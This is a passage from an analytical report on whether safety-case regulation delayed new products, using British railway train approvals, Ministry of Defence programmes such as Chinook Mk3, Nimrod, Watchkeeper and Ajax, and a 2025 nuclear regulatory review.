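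*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati and colleagues, 2023) examines a British programme in which teams at several hospitals, where the method was new, wrote safety cases for particular parts of patient care. It draws on interviews with participants and the finished documents. Staff valued the systematic search for hazards, which revealed problems they had not fully recognised. But the quality of the safety cases varied, and the teams often lacked the authority or money to fix what they found. A hospital ward can't hire more nurses or replace the hospital's computer system by itself, whereas an oil company can usually replace a valve on its own platform.

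This study could trace how a safety case changed people's work, which can't be seen in accident totals. It did not establish whether fewer patients came to harm, and the hospitals wrote their cases voluntarily, without a regulator who could stop them from operating. Measuring the effect of a compulsory regime would require records of harm and spending from before it began. Ideally, the requirement would also be phased in, so that researchers could compare hospitals already subject to it with those that weren't yet. That comparison wasn't possible in the offshore industry, because every existing installation had the same deadline.

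## Audits of late trains on the British railway

Audits of late products can help show how long safety cases delayed them, which accident totals can't. After privatisation in 1996, British train companies ordered more than 4,500 new carriages for about £4.2 billion, and most of the orders were late. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, examined the causes in *Improving passenger rail services through new trains* (2004). Safety approval was one cause, but a new train needed several kinds of approval, not all of which were safety cases.

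### Three approvals for one train

Any company that ran trains needed a railway safety case covering its whole operation. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, Railtrack, the company in charge of the track, could not let trains run until HSE had accepted Railtrack's own safety case. Johnson explains in *Safety Cases* that train operators submitted their safety cases to Railtrack, and the railway inspectorate, then part of HSE, checked that Railtrack had considered them properly. An operator also had to revise its safety case to cover a new type of train.

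The train also needed its own safety case. The builder and operator had to show, for example, that the train would fit through the tunnels on its route and that its motors would not interfere with the signals. Railtrack decided whether to accept this vehicle safety case, and Network Rail took over the job when it replaced Railtrack in 2002.

The operator also needed the inspectorate's approval to bring the train into service, under a different set of 1994 regulations on new works, plant and equipment. The operator's evidence included the track company's opinion that the train's risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

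| Approval | What it covered | Who decided at first | Who decided after the 2000 regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway safety case | A company's whole operation | Railtrack, for train operators | HSE |
| Vehicle safety case | A new train on particular routes | Railtrack | Railtrack, then Network Rail |
| Inspectorate approval | A new train entering service | The railway inspectorate | The railway inspectorate |

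The vehicle safety case is the most useful of these for judging the effect on innovation, because it was specific to a new product.

### What ministers told Parliament

In February 1996 an MP asked how many rail vehicles were waiting for Railtrack to complete its safety procedure. The minister replied that Railtrack denied keeping any vehicle out of service (Hansard, 1996). Manufacturers and operators were still preparing their safety assessments.

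Three months later Lord Berkeley asked whether £400 million of new trains was awaiting approval, and whether the process could take two years. According to Hansard, the minister, Viscount Goschen, replied that the government had no figure for the value, but that safety procedures were not delaying the trains. He said some of them weren't ready for other engineering reasons. He added that Railtrack could accept a well-reasoned safety case in weeks, and had found this fairly simple when the builder developed the case alongside the design. The long waits arose when the builder wrote the case afterwards.

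This doesn't quite support the denial. If only some of the trains had engineering problems, others may have been waiting for a safety case alone. A train that waits while its builder writes a safety case is delayed by the requirement to have one, however quickly Railtrack then reads it. Both ministers also relied on Railtrack's account of its own performance.

The safety cases were probably written late because the train designs predated the regulations. Train companies ordered no new passenger trains in 1994 or 1995, according to the National Audit Office, so any passenger train waiting for approval in early 1996 was almost certainly designed before the regulations, when its builder had little reason to write a safety case alongside the design. This kind of delay comes from applying a new duty to half-finished products, and it should end once those products are in service.

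But new trains were still late in January 2001, when another minister told the Commons that 750 vehicles, or about 200 trains, had been delayed. The minister attributed this partly to the "rigorous safety approvals process" and partly to technical faults that appeared only once the trains were running (Hansard, 2001). By then, builders had known about safety cases for almost seven years. The minister did not say how much of the delay each cause explained, or which approvals were responsible.

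### How late the trains were, and what operators blamed

By November 2003 manufacturers had fully delivered 30 train orders, and in 23 of them the first carriage had entered service late. These delays averaged more than seven months, and the longest lasted more than two and a half years.

The National Audit Office measured delays from the delivery date in the manufacturing contract, not from the date when the train would have arrived without safety approvals. Some manufacturers had promised dates they couldn't meet in order to win the work, so part of the seven-month delay is due to those promises rather than to approvals. But a realistic contract would already have allowed time for approvals, and this measure leaves that time out.

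Fifteen operators had introduced new trains when the auditors surveyed them in 2003, and 12 of the 15 had done so late. They gave these causes:

| Cause of delay | Operators that named it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing problems | 12 |
| Problems with track, signals and other infrastructure | 11 |
| Inadequate or multiple standards | 9 |
| Management problems | 7 |

Operators could name several causes, and the audit did not divide the months of delay between them. They also had a reason to blame others, because the government could demand compensation for passengers when an operator missed its deadline. (It obtained compensation for only two of the 23 late orders.)

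The manufacturing problems included faulty parts, late deliveries from subcontractors and defective software. They arose partly because experienced engineers and managers left for other industries during the gap in orders around privatisation. Orders then jumped from 12 carriages in 1996 to 458 in 1997 and 937 in 1998, and the remaining staff couldn't keep up.

Some of the infrastructure problems were unrelated to safety approval. On the lines south of London, the power supply was too weak for the new trains, which were heavier, accelerated faster and had air conditioning. The Strategic Rail Authority, the government body that oversaw the industry, expected up to 300 finished carriages to stand idle in early 2004 because the infrastructure was not ready for them.

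The lack of a complete record of Railtrack's network also made approval harder, because a builder can't easily show that a train won't interfere with the signals if nobody knows exactly what equipment is beside the track. Two manufacturers complained formally in 1999. In 2001 the Rail Regulator, who enforced Railtrack's licence, concluded that some industry standards were unfit for purpose because they did not require Railtrack to provide the information that train designers needed.

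The complaint about standards is partly evidence against prescriptive rules. Much of the network was more than 100 years old and did not comply with current standards, so a train could meet every standard and still be unable to run on its route. Operators and manufacturers then had to do further work to get the train accepted. Five operators, however, said they had been delayed because their finished trains turned out not to comply with every standard.

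The whole process involved at least nine organisations and 60 key stages, with no agreed timetable. Network Rail had little reason to hurry, because it was not a party to the contracts for new trains and its main aim was to keep risk off the network, especially after a fatal derailment at Hatfield in October 2000. Virgin Trains had signed contracts with Railtrack in 1998 that covered information and access for testing. The Rail Regulator encouraged other operators to do the same, but none did. The contracts did not fully solve the problem, since Virgin's CrossCountry company still missed its January 2001 deadline for new trains.

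The authorities estimated that late delivery cost passengers less than £1 million for one order of trains and £46 million for CrossCountry's. Most of the £46 million came from slower journeys, which were partly due to unfinished track work.

### Testing, and a manufacturer new to Britain

A builder needed test results to complete a train's safety case, but Network Rail had to accept an earlier version of the case before the builder could test the train on the network. Network Rail usually restricted how the train could run until the builder had shown that it was safe. Britain had no test track open to all manufacturers, and busy lines had little room for trials. Some trains therefore completed their testing with passengers on board.

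All 15 operators had reliability problems with their new trains. First Great Western's were supposed to run 31,000 miles between faults, but were running only 1,800 after 15 months in service. Faster acceptance would not have helped passengers much if it had only brought such unreliable trains into service sooner. Some of the delay was probably useful, and on some orders more testing would have justified a longer wait.

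Siemens had never supplied these trains to Britain when it won the largest order in the country's history, for 785 carriages. It doubted that it would get enough time on British tracks, so it spent £10 million making its German test centre resemble the lines south of London. That was about £13,000 per carriage, or 1.4% of the average price of a new one. For a newcomer with an order for 50 carriages, the same spending would have added £200,000 to each, more than a fifth of the price. A small foreign company would therefore have found it much harder to enter the market than Siemens did.

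There is little sign that approvals pushed companies towards familiar designs. Companies ordered 13 new designs after privatisation, when Britain already had dozens, and almost every order differed from earlier ones, even for the same class of train. The auditors thought Britain's trains were not standardised enough.

### A judgement that came after the train was built

HSE advised companies to apply the ALARP test while they were designing a train, but the National Audit Office found that the assessment sometimes took place only after the train had been built. A panel of Network Rail staff then reviewed the vehicle safety case and judged whether the risks were ALARP.

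These panels did not routinely use clear criteria or thresholds, and they did not refer to their earlier decisions on similar trains, so a builder couldn't work out from the last accepted train what the next one would need. A new industry standard in April 2003 was supposed to make the criteria clearer, but most of the late trains had been designed long before then.

A panel might also expect more of a finished train than it would have when the builder fixed the design, because ALARP is meant to raise standards gradually as better measures become practicable. Trains took an average of 32 months to go from order to service, long enough for opinions to change. If the panel wasn't satisfied, the builder had to supply more evidence or alter the train, and return for another review.

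Late assessment can also make a train less safe. Suppose a fire barrier would bring safety benefits worth £2 million over the life of a fleet, and the company must fit it unless it costs more than three times that amount. At the design stage the barrier costs £1 million, so the company has to include it. Once the trains are built, fitting it would mean stripping out the interiors, which raises the cost to £10 million. The company can now argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Passengers either lose a worthwhile measure or wait while the company and the panel argue.

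### Safer trains that waited while older ones ran

The auditors' most serious criticism was that panel approvals delayed safer new trains while less safe old ones kept running. The old trains were "Mark 1" carriages, built between 1951 and 1974. Their bodies were relatively weak, one carriage tended to ride over the next in a collision, and passengers could open the doors while the train was moving. The law required operators to withdraw them all by the end of 2004, but 1,738 were still in service in early 2003.

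The delay happened because the ALARP test compares a new train with the safest version that is reasonably practicable, not with the train it will replace. A new train that falls slightly short of that standard may still be much safer than the old one, which passengers keep riding while the argument about the shortfall continues. Some European countries accepted a new train if it was as safe as existing ones. That rule would have avoided this delay, but it would also have given manufacturers less reason to improve on existing trains.

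The auditors did not estimate how many people the delay had killed or injured, and the number may have been small. By March 2003, nine months before the general deadline, operators had fitted every remaining Mark 1 carriage with the system that brakes trains at red signals, as required. Approvals weren't the only reason the old trains stayed in service. Operators placed four orders, for 910 replacement carriages, only in 2002 and 2003, and many of the new trains could not have run without more electrical power.

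### Whether the law was at fault

Some members of the auditors' expert panel thought that the general duty behind ALARP and the 1994 regulations on approving new equipment were unsuitable for trains and a main source of uncertainty and delay. Other people in the industry thought the law was sound but companies and officials were interpreting and applying it badly.

The evidence favours the second view, though not decisively. Seven of the 30 completed orders arrived early or on time under the same law. A group that the government set up in late 1999 to clear a backlog of late trains helped to limit further delays on some orders by improving communication, without any change in the rules. If acceptance in 1996 took only weeks for a case written alongside the design, the duty didn't have to cause long delays. But Parliament had chosen a test without a fixed threshold, so some of the uncertainty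 was a foreseeable result of the law.

The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee took up the auditors' findings in July 2004. It mainly blamed the Strategic Rail Authority for failing to control costs and manage a fragmented industry, according to Public Finance's *MPs blame SRA for poor procurement of rolling stock* (2004). It also asked HSE to reconsider how operators had to show that a new train's risks were ALARP.

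The government replied in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Thirty-second to the Thirty-fourth and Thirty-sixth Reports* (2004). It accepted that there had been "difficulties with the application of the ALARP test" and wanted companies to settle safety questions at the design stage. It planned to replace the existing approval of new trains with a system in which independent bodies, supervised by HSE, checked each train against clear criteria. Companies would still be subject to the flexible ALARP test but would know more precisely what their trains had to pass.

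### What changed in 2000 and 2006

The first important reform, the 2000 regulations, required operators to get their railway safety cases accepted by HSE, according to *Safety assessment in railway* (An, Wright and colleagues, 2002). The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash also wanted the inspectorate to do this work, according to *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, by Thompsons, a law firm that represents trade unions. Under the regulations, Railtrack no longer judged the companies that paid to use its track. But Railtrack, and later Network Rail, continued to judge the vehicle safety cases, which were the ones that could hold up a new train.

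The 2006 regulations went further, replacing the operator's railway safety case with a safety certificate (Department for Transport, *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations*, 2006). To get one, a main-line operator had to show the regulator that it had an adequate system for managing safety. The regulator had four months to decide once it had all the information, and the certificate lasted up to five years. Operators now had to notify the regulator of major changes instead of getting its agreement. This reduced the paperwork, but an operator still could not run trains without the regulator's certificate.

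The inspectorate also stopped approving each new train. European technical rules would govern new trains on about 40% of the network. Elsewhere, a company that introduced a significant new risk needed an independent and competent person, who could be one of its own employees, to verify that the design was safe.

Heritage railways, which run historic trains and often depend on volunteers, opposed ending the inspectorate's approvals, which most of them had received free of charge. Larger ones could probably find a qualified person among their own staff, but smaller ones might have to hire a consultant at commercial rates. The government let heritage railways and tramways keep applying for approval under the old rules until 2008. Ending official approval may not help small organisations if they then have to pay for expertise the regulator had supplied.

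Using figures from HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations*, the accompanying impact assessment estimated that a new safety case cost a train operator £70,000 to £120,000. The average order for new trains was worth about £90 million, so even the higher figure was only 0.13% of an order. Over ten years, the switch to certificates would save a typical operator up to £81,000 or cost it up to £50,000.

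The assessment listed no benefit from getting new trains into service sooner. That is only weak evidence that officials expected none, because separate regulations would bring in the European rules for main-line trains. The assessment also assumed that no new companies would enter the main-line industry during the ten years it covered, so it couldn't have shown any effect on entry.

The clearest sign of faster delivery predates the 2006 reform. By November 2003, 378 carriages had entered service to replace the Mark 1s, and by September 2004 about 1,000 had, according to HM Treasury, which credited a programme that brought together operators, Network Rail and the Strategic Rail Authority. Delivery could evidently speed up under the old approvals. However, many of these carriages were probably copies of trains that Network Rail had already accepted, which should have been easier to approve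 than a new design.

A comparison of delivery times before and after 2006 would be hard to interpret. Network Rail expected to complete its record of the network in 2005, manufacturers had regained experienced staff, and the European rules were arriving in stages. If trains ordered after 2006 were delivered closer to schedule, any of these changes could be the reason.

### How much of the delay safety cases caused

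Safety cases probably caused some of the lateness, but less than manufacturing and infrastructure problems did. The National Audit Office gives a believable account of how late and unclear ALARP judgements delayed trains, and the government largely accepted it. But 12 of 15 operators named manufacturing problems as a cause, and many of the infrastructure problems would have existed under any safety law.

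The safety case's share of a delay can't be calculated by counting causes, because delays can overlap. Suppose a train's software takes six months to fix, and its safety case takes seven months to finish and get accepted. If both jobs happen at the same time, abolishing the safety case would bring the train into service only one month earlier. If the builder can't start the safety case until the software works, the total delay is 13 months, and abolishing the safety case would save seven.

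The avoidable part of the delay came mainly from how the industry used safety cases. A panel could have kept the ALARP test and still prevented many late changes by reviewing each design before construction, against published criteria and its own earlier decisions. Estimating how much time this would have saved would require the start and finish dates of each stage for the 23 late orders. The auditors' map of the process shows the order of the stages but not how long each took.

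## Defence equipment held back, and equipment that should have been

Unlike Network Rail, which had little to gain from a new train, the Ministry of Defence judges the safety of equipment that it has ordered, paid for and may need in a war. One would therefore expect it to accept weak safety cases more readily, and inquiries into four troubled programmes only partly support this. The ministry kept new helicopters in storage for years because it couldn't show that their software was safe. But it accepted safety cases for an aircraft that then caught fire in the air, and for an armoured vehicle whose crews reported injuries from noise and vibration. The fourth programme, a drone, was late for several reasons, including certification.

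### A ministry on both sides of the safety case

The ministry's main rules on managing safety are in Defence Standard 00-56, which it writes into its contracts. Since 1996 it has used the standard to require safety cases from suppliers. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* dates the military regime only to 2002, probably because the ministry extended the duty to aircraft already in service around then. The duty is contractual, so the ministry can choose to accept equipment that does not meet it.

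The Ajax armoured vehicle shows how the ministry divides responsibility for safety. Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), its buying organisation, had to get the vehicles delivered and also ensure that their design was safe. Army commanders were responsible for the risk to their crews. The safety regulator and the scientists who advised DE&S were also part of the ministry. According to Sheldon's *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023), the manufacturer and DE&S signed the safety case for the design, and DE&S and the Army signed the one that allowed soldiers to train in the vehicle.

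### Eight helicopters without their source code

In 1995 the ministry ordered 14 Chinook helicopters from Boeing and later had eight of them modified for special operations, at a cost of about £259 million, according to 4NI's *MoD Chinook affair is a gold standard cock up says chairman*. Boeing delivered these eight, known as the Mk3, in 2001. The ministry then found it couldn't show that the cockpit software met British military airworthiness rules.

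The reason, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), was that the ministry had chosen cheaper, modified cockpit electronics but its contract did not secure access to the source code, the program as engineers wrote it. Assessors can't test a complex program in every situation a pilot might meet, so they also need the code to check how it works. Army Technology reported that the ministry asked for the code only after buying the helicopters, and that Boeing refused. The ministry admitted the mistake but denied that it had been trying to save money.

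The helicopters could fly only in clear weather and above 500 feet, according to Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004). At the time, the ministry expected to spend another £127 million and get them into service by 2007, nine years late. The original date was therefore 1998, so about three years of the delay had passed before Boeing delivered any helicopter that could be refused.

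The repair was slow as well. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* (2008) describes the "Fix to Field" project, which was supposed to make the Mk3 usable as designed. In March 2007 the ministry cancelled the project because commanders in Afghanistan needed helicopters, and decided to convert all eight Mk3s to the ordinary Mk2 standard. This would make them available two years sooner but leave them less capable. The auditors concluded that the conversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had moved faster on the first project. The total cost would be about £422 million, or £53 million per helicopter. The first converted Chinook did not make its test flight until 2009.

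The airworthiness rules delayed the Mk3, which the Royal Air Force could otherwise have started using in 2001. But the ministry knew when it signed the contract that it would have to satisfy its own rules, and a clause giving it access to the code might have avoided most of the delay. The assessors couldn't tell whether the software was dangerous, and under a safety-case regime, an unknown risk of this kind is a reason to wait.

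Waiting also carried risks, as it had for passengers in the old Mark 1 trains. To make up for the missing Mk3s, the ministry fitted night-vision equipment to older Chinooks, a solution the National Audit Office called imperfect. *Chinooks delay 'endangers lives'*, a news report on the committee's findings, said the equipment had been linked to two crashes. The committee asked the ministry to consider whether accepting such risks was consistent with its approach to airworthiness.

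The ministry had put an earlier fleet of Chinooks into service with engine-control software that its own airworthiness assessors had not approved, according to Collins in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate*. In 1994 one of these helicopters crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing 29 people. Some specialists suspected the software, but the cause has been disputed ever since. This may help explain why the ministry was more cautious about the Mk3.

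### Nimrod and the safety case as paperwork

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had an accepted safety case, written by the manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod team. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

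The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out who was responsible and to examine how the armed forces produced safety cases. His report, published on 28 October 2009, made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the main dangers.

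In an extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, Haddon-Cave explains that because the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, the people writing the safety case assumed it was "safe anyway" and treated the work as a form to fill in. They took for granted the safety that the case should have tested. The ministry then accepted BAE's work with little challenge, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, and Haddon-Cave regretted that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked intelligent questions about it.

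Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. This is a stronger claim for safety cases than any drawn from the offshore accident statistics, because it concerns a particular fault in a particular aircraft, but he made it with hindsight. An investigator who knows roughly where a fire started knows which pages to read most closely, while the people who wrote the safety case had to examine the whole aircraft. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reported BAE's reply that the cause of the accident would never be finally determined. Even if BAE was right, that would not excuse the errors in the safety case.

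The safety case caused no delay, because the Nimrod was already in service and kept flying while BAE wrote the document. The ministry paid for the safety case but got almost none of the protection it was meant to provide. HSE had worried about this kind of "paper safety" in the offshore industry.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none. According to Risktec, his six principles were that the documents should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". A long case can hide a serious hazard among hundreds of trivial ones. It also costs more, and the extra money does not improve safety if nobody uses the document. He wanted cases to be home-grown because outsourcing can leave the people who fly and maintain an aircraft unaware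 of what its safety case depends on.

Most of these changes should also make safety cases cheaper, which would help innovation. But the advice against outsourcing could make them more expensive for a small company that relies on consultants, because it would have to recruit its own specialists.

The ministry also followed his advice to set up a stronger regulator. The Military Aviation Authority began work in 2010, with the power to set rules for military aircraft and decide whether they are fit to fly. It is part of the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and operate the aircraft.

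### Watchkeeper under the new regulator

Watchkeeper, an Army surveillance drone built by Thales, was one of the first new aircraft to come before this regulator. It was a version of the Hermes 450, which had been in service since 1998. According to The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025), Watchkeeper first flew in Britain in 2010 and received a certificate from the Military Aviation Authority in 2014.

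The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Watchkeepers* (2015) described the drones as four years late and barely used. Thales told the Bureau that improvements to Britain's aircraft safety rules and certification had added to the delays. This is plausible, because the new regulator opened in the year of the first British flight, so Thales had to satisfy an authority that had not existed when it designed the aircraft. Trains that were half-finished when the 1994 railway regulations arrived faced much the same problem.

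But Thales had an obvious reason to blame the rules, and it didn't say how many months of delay they had caused. Watchkeeper also had crashes and went over budget. A drone that crashes during development would probably be late under any rules, and a regulator that asks for more evidence about it may be exposing a real fault.

Despite the 2014 certificate, Watchkeeper failed in November 2017 to get the full clearance it needed for routine training and operations, according to UAS Vision's *Watchkeeper Misses Full Operating Capability Milestone*. By then the Army had more than 50 of the drones, and development had taken over a decade, according to The War Zone's *The UK Has Spent Nearly 15 Years Developing Watchkeeper Drones*.

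In January 2018 the ministry's top civil servant, Stephen Lovegrove, told Parliament that despite the lack of clearance, commanders could still send the Army's Watchkeeper drones on operations under an emergency clearance. Drone Wars found this alarming in *Government spending watchdog highlights “significant issues” for UK drone projects* (2019), because it suggested that the Army might fly unsafe drones.

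One argument for such an exception is that a commander can weigh the danger from the drone against the danger to soldiers who have to fight without it, which the railway's ALARP panels did not do for old and new trains. But if the rules restrict a drone most in peacetime, its crews may go to war with too little practice.

How much of the total delay came from certification is unknown, and drones can be late without certification problems. The Royal Air Force's Protector drone ran more than two years late, and the ministry chose to delay it because of budget pressure, according to UAS Vision's *NAO Questions UK’s Protector UAV Value For Money* (2021).

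Critics have long said that the ministry is too cautious. One told the Bureau in 2015 that it too often held out for perfect equipment when good equipment would do. The ministry replied that Watchkeeper had already proved its value in Afghanistan. In November 2026 an MP complained that defence reporting might "perpetuate risk aversion" in the ministry, according to *Does the UK dislike defence journalists?* (Thomas, 2026). The latest Ajax review, published the same month, describes officials who had done too little about risks they had been warned of.

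### Ajax and the qualified safety case

Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles. In 2010 the ministry gave General Dynamics a contract to design them, and in 2014, before the design was finished, it gave the company another to build 589. The design started from an existing vehicle, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the ministry's 1,200 requirements had in effect turned it into a new one. The Chinook Mk3 and Watchkeeper were also modified versions of proven machines. In each case, the changes meant that the original's good record was no longer enough to show that the new version was safe.

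The Ajax contract had a gap much like the one in the Chinook contract. DE&S staff told Sheldon that it set no particular standard for noise or vibration and only required the vehicle to comply with general workplace law, which was hard to apply to an armoured vehicle. Without an agreed limit, staff found it difficult to hold the manufacturer to account.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | A ministry safety notice called for design changes to reduce vibration, and nobody acted on it |
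| December 2019 | General Dynamics and DE&S signed the safety case for the design; trial crews reported vibration |
| May 2020 | The land safety regulator issued a report on the concerns, which was withdrawn the next day |
| July 2020 | DE&S and the Army signed the safety case that allowed training |
| November 2020 | The head of the programme banned driving the vehicles, and the minister first heard of the problem |
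| March to June 2021 | Trials restarted, then stopped again after further vibration tests |
| November 2025 | The ministry declared the first vehicles ready for operations, then halted an exercise after soldiers reported symptoms |
| January 2026 | The minister withdrew that declaration |

The safety case did cause some delay at first. The ministry reported internally in 2019 that producing acceptable safety cases was holding up early vehicles. But this was far from the only problem, as the manufacturer had missed eight of 11 critical milestones that year. The ministry should have had 27 vehicles by the end of 2019. A DE&S manager counted none as delivered, although two had gone to the Army's trials unit.

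DE&S signed a "qualified" safety case, although it could have refused to sign until it had better evidence. The safety case stated that the design had not been fully shown to be safe, but that crews could operate the vehicle safely within certain limits. One control was a calculator for noise and vibration. The ministry's scientists had doubts about relying on it, and Army crews reported vibration in the first days of rehearsals. Under HSE's offshore principles, changing the design would have been preferable.

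Sheldon concluded that time pressure played an important part in the decision. The Army's commanders were frustrated by the delay in signing and had told DE&S that it was urgent. Leaders also said that safety must never be compromised, but the target date of July 2020 was supposed to be "immovable". DE&S had to both deliver the vehicles and vouch for their safety, and in practice its staff had to choose between the two.

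The calculations in the safety case were also weak. In a December 2021 statement to Parliament, published by UK Defence Journal, a defence minister said the ministry had used the manufacturer's figures without checking them independently. By then the ministry had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from the vehicles. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health and 17 were still seeing specialists, according to Overt Defense's *“Complex Combination” Of Institutional Weaknesses Allowed Ajax-Related Hearing Injuries* (2021).

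The Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), by its safety director David King, found that DE&S had not accurately passed on the experts' warnings to the Army, and that the regulator for land equipment provided far less scrutiny than its counterparts for aircraft and ships. The ministry had strengthened aviation regulation after Nimrod, and its aviation regulator withheld full clearance from Watchkeeper, whereas weaker scrutiny of land equipment let Ajax through. Two programmes are too few to prove that the regulators made the difference, but the contrast fits Hopkins's argument that safety cases depend on a strong and independent regulator.

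More procedure might not have helped. The Public Accounts Committee blamed the slow response partly on overly complicated safety processes, and asked the ministry to simplify them. Sheldon found that people in different parts of the ministry had each assumed somebody else would notice a serious problem.

In January 2023 the ministry's top civil servant said there was a workable solution to the noise and vibration. Luke Pollard, the minister responsible for Ajax, was still worried about its safety in November 2025 and asked five senior officials and officers about it. They reassured him that the problems were in the past, and the next day, 5 November, he declared the first vehicles ready for operations. An exercise on Salisbury Plain later that month stopped after eight days because soldiers had symptoms. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) gives the number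 affected as 33, and *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) gives it as 35. In January 2026 Pollard withdrew the declaration, and the head of the programme lost the job after a review found that safety issues had not reached senior enough people.

Jonathan Simcock, an engineering and project specialist, published a further review on 30 November 2026. He found that the vehicles had been unreliable and hard to operate when the ministry declared them ready, and that their quality fell well short of what real operations would require. Sheldon had already described many of the failings, even though the ministry had since replaced the whole leadership. Simcock therefore blamed the organisation's culture and systems more than individuals. Lynch (2026) reported in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* that soldiers had not been listened to.

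On the same day the ministry added £2.2 billion to the programme, bringing the total to about £8.5 billion. Pollard said that most of the increase would pay for maintenance and support the ministry had always planned, although some headlines presented it as the price of fixing Ajax. The cost of the safety failures is therefore less than £2.2 billion, but how much less is unknown.

Signing the safety case in 2019 was meant to save time, but almost seven years later the vehicle still had no valid declaration that it was ready. Refusing to sign might have been quicker, because it would have forced the ministry and General Dynamics to deal with the vibration while they had fewer finished vehicles to modify. But it might also have led to a long dispute over a contract that set no vibration limit.

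### Why these cases can't give a rate

These four programmes attracted inquiries because something had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often safety cases delay equipment or fail to stop unsafe use. Suppose safety cases cause serious trouble in ten of 100 programmes. If officials investigate eight of those ten and four of the other 90, two-thirds of the inquiries will be into programmes where safety cases caused serious trouble, even though only a tenth of all programmes had that problem.

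Defence projects are also normally late. The National Audit Office found that the ministry's 32 largest projects would become fully operational more than two years late on average, according to Forces News' *Watchdog Warns Major British Defence Projects Are 'Undeliverable'*. Armoured vehicles have a particularly poor record. The National Audit Office's *The cost-effective delivery of an armoured vehicle capability* (2011) lists three earlier projects that the ministry cancelled or suspended after spending £321 million. RUSI, a defence research institute, argued that such failures had left industry and government without the expertise they needed for Ajax. A few years' delay on a new vehicle is therefore weak evidence that its safety case slowed it down.

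A better sample would include programmes that nobody complained about. The National Audit Office's *Defence capabilities* (2020) came closer to this by choosing projects that were passing a major milestone, but it used them to illustrate how the ministry worked. It found that the ministry could declare a milestone met before the equipment had passed all its tests, often because progress was "good enough". To measure the effect of safety cases, a researcher would need the date of each safety case, the date the equipment was otherwise ready, and any design changes the case had led to. The design changes matter because no inquiry is held into an accident that a safety case prevented.

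## Recent reviews of nuclear power and high-rise building

British nuclear plants have needed safety cases since 1959, longer than any other industry in this record. In 2025 the government commissioned a taskforce of five, led by the economist John Fingleton, to review regulation across the whole nuclear industry, rather than just in projects that had gone wrong. Fingleton (2025) concluded in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that regulation was central to the decline of British nuclear building, and that safety cases had grown too long for any one person to read and understand. He still wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter.

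### The review's evidence and diagnosis

The taskforce issued two calls for evidence, held workshops and visited nuclear sites. It did not cite individual submissions, partly so that people would speak openly, so readers can't tell who supplied a particular story or check it against the documents. Many participants had an interest in lighter regulation, and the government had asked for "radical reforms".

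Fingleton twice calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, without citing a source. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how much of the extra cost comes from regulation.

Fingleton blames delay and high costs on three drivers. Regulators and companies avoid risk because the system punishes failure but can't reward success. They put process before results, since a thorough procedure protects them if something goes wrong. Neither has much to gain from lowering the cost to the public. These drivers underlie five regulatory problems, most of which have little to do with safety cases.

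| Problem | Example from the review | Link to safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented oversight | After a change of regulator, a company lost approval for its asbestos removal plan and 12 months of work | Weak |
| Disproportionate decisions | A reactor designer added expensive filters for a negligible gain in safety | Direct |
| Flawed legislation | Companies must show that each new reactor design's benefits justify its radiation, even for familiar types | Weak |
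| Government indecision | Ministers' decisions often have no time limit | Weak |
| Weak industry incentives | Contracts repay a company's costs and add a profit margin | Indirect, because the company has little reason to resist extra safety measures |

### How good practice becomes a requirement

Fingleton argues that regulation stifles innovation mainly through "relevant good practice", the established methods that a company may depart from if it can justify an alternative. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) covers good practice in its guidance for inspectors.

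Companies often treat this guidance as a list of requirements, because following it seems the easiest way to win acceptance. Those short of experienced staff depend on it most. Inspectors also come to expect what the guidance describes. When a new plant goes beyond it, its design can become the good practice that inspectors judge the next plant against. Standards therefore rise even if nobody has found a new danger, and a company with an unfamiliar design has to explain why it differs from the latest plant.

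ONR's radiation targets show how this can happen. Its target for people living near a plant starts from a risk of death that British regulators consider broadly acceptable, one in a million a year. It then assumes that each sievert of radiation, a unit of dose, adds 5% to a person's chance of dying of cancer:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The legal limit for exposing the public is 1 millisievert a year. Formally, ONR's target is only the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more, but Fingleton found that companies and inspectors treat it as a goal. The regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because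 radiation had turned out to be more dangerous.

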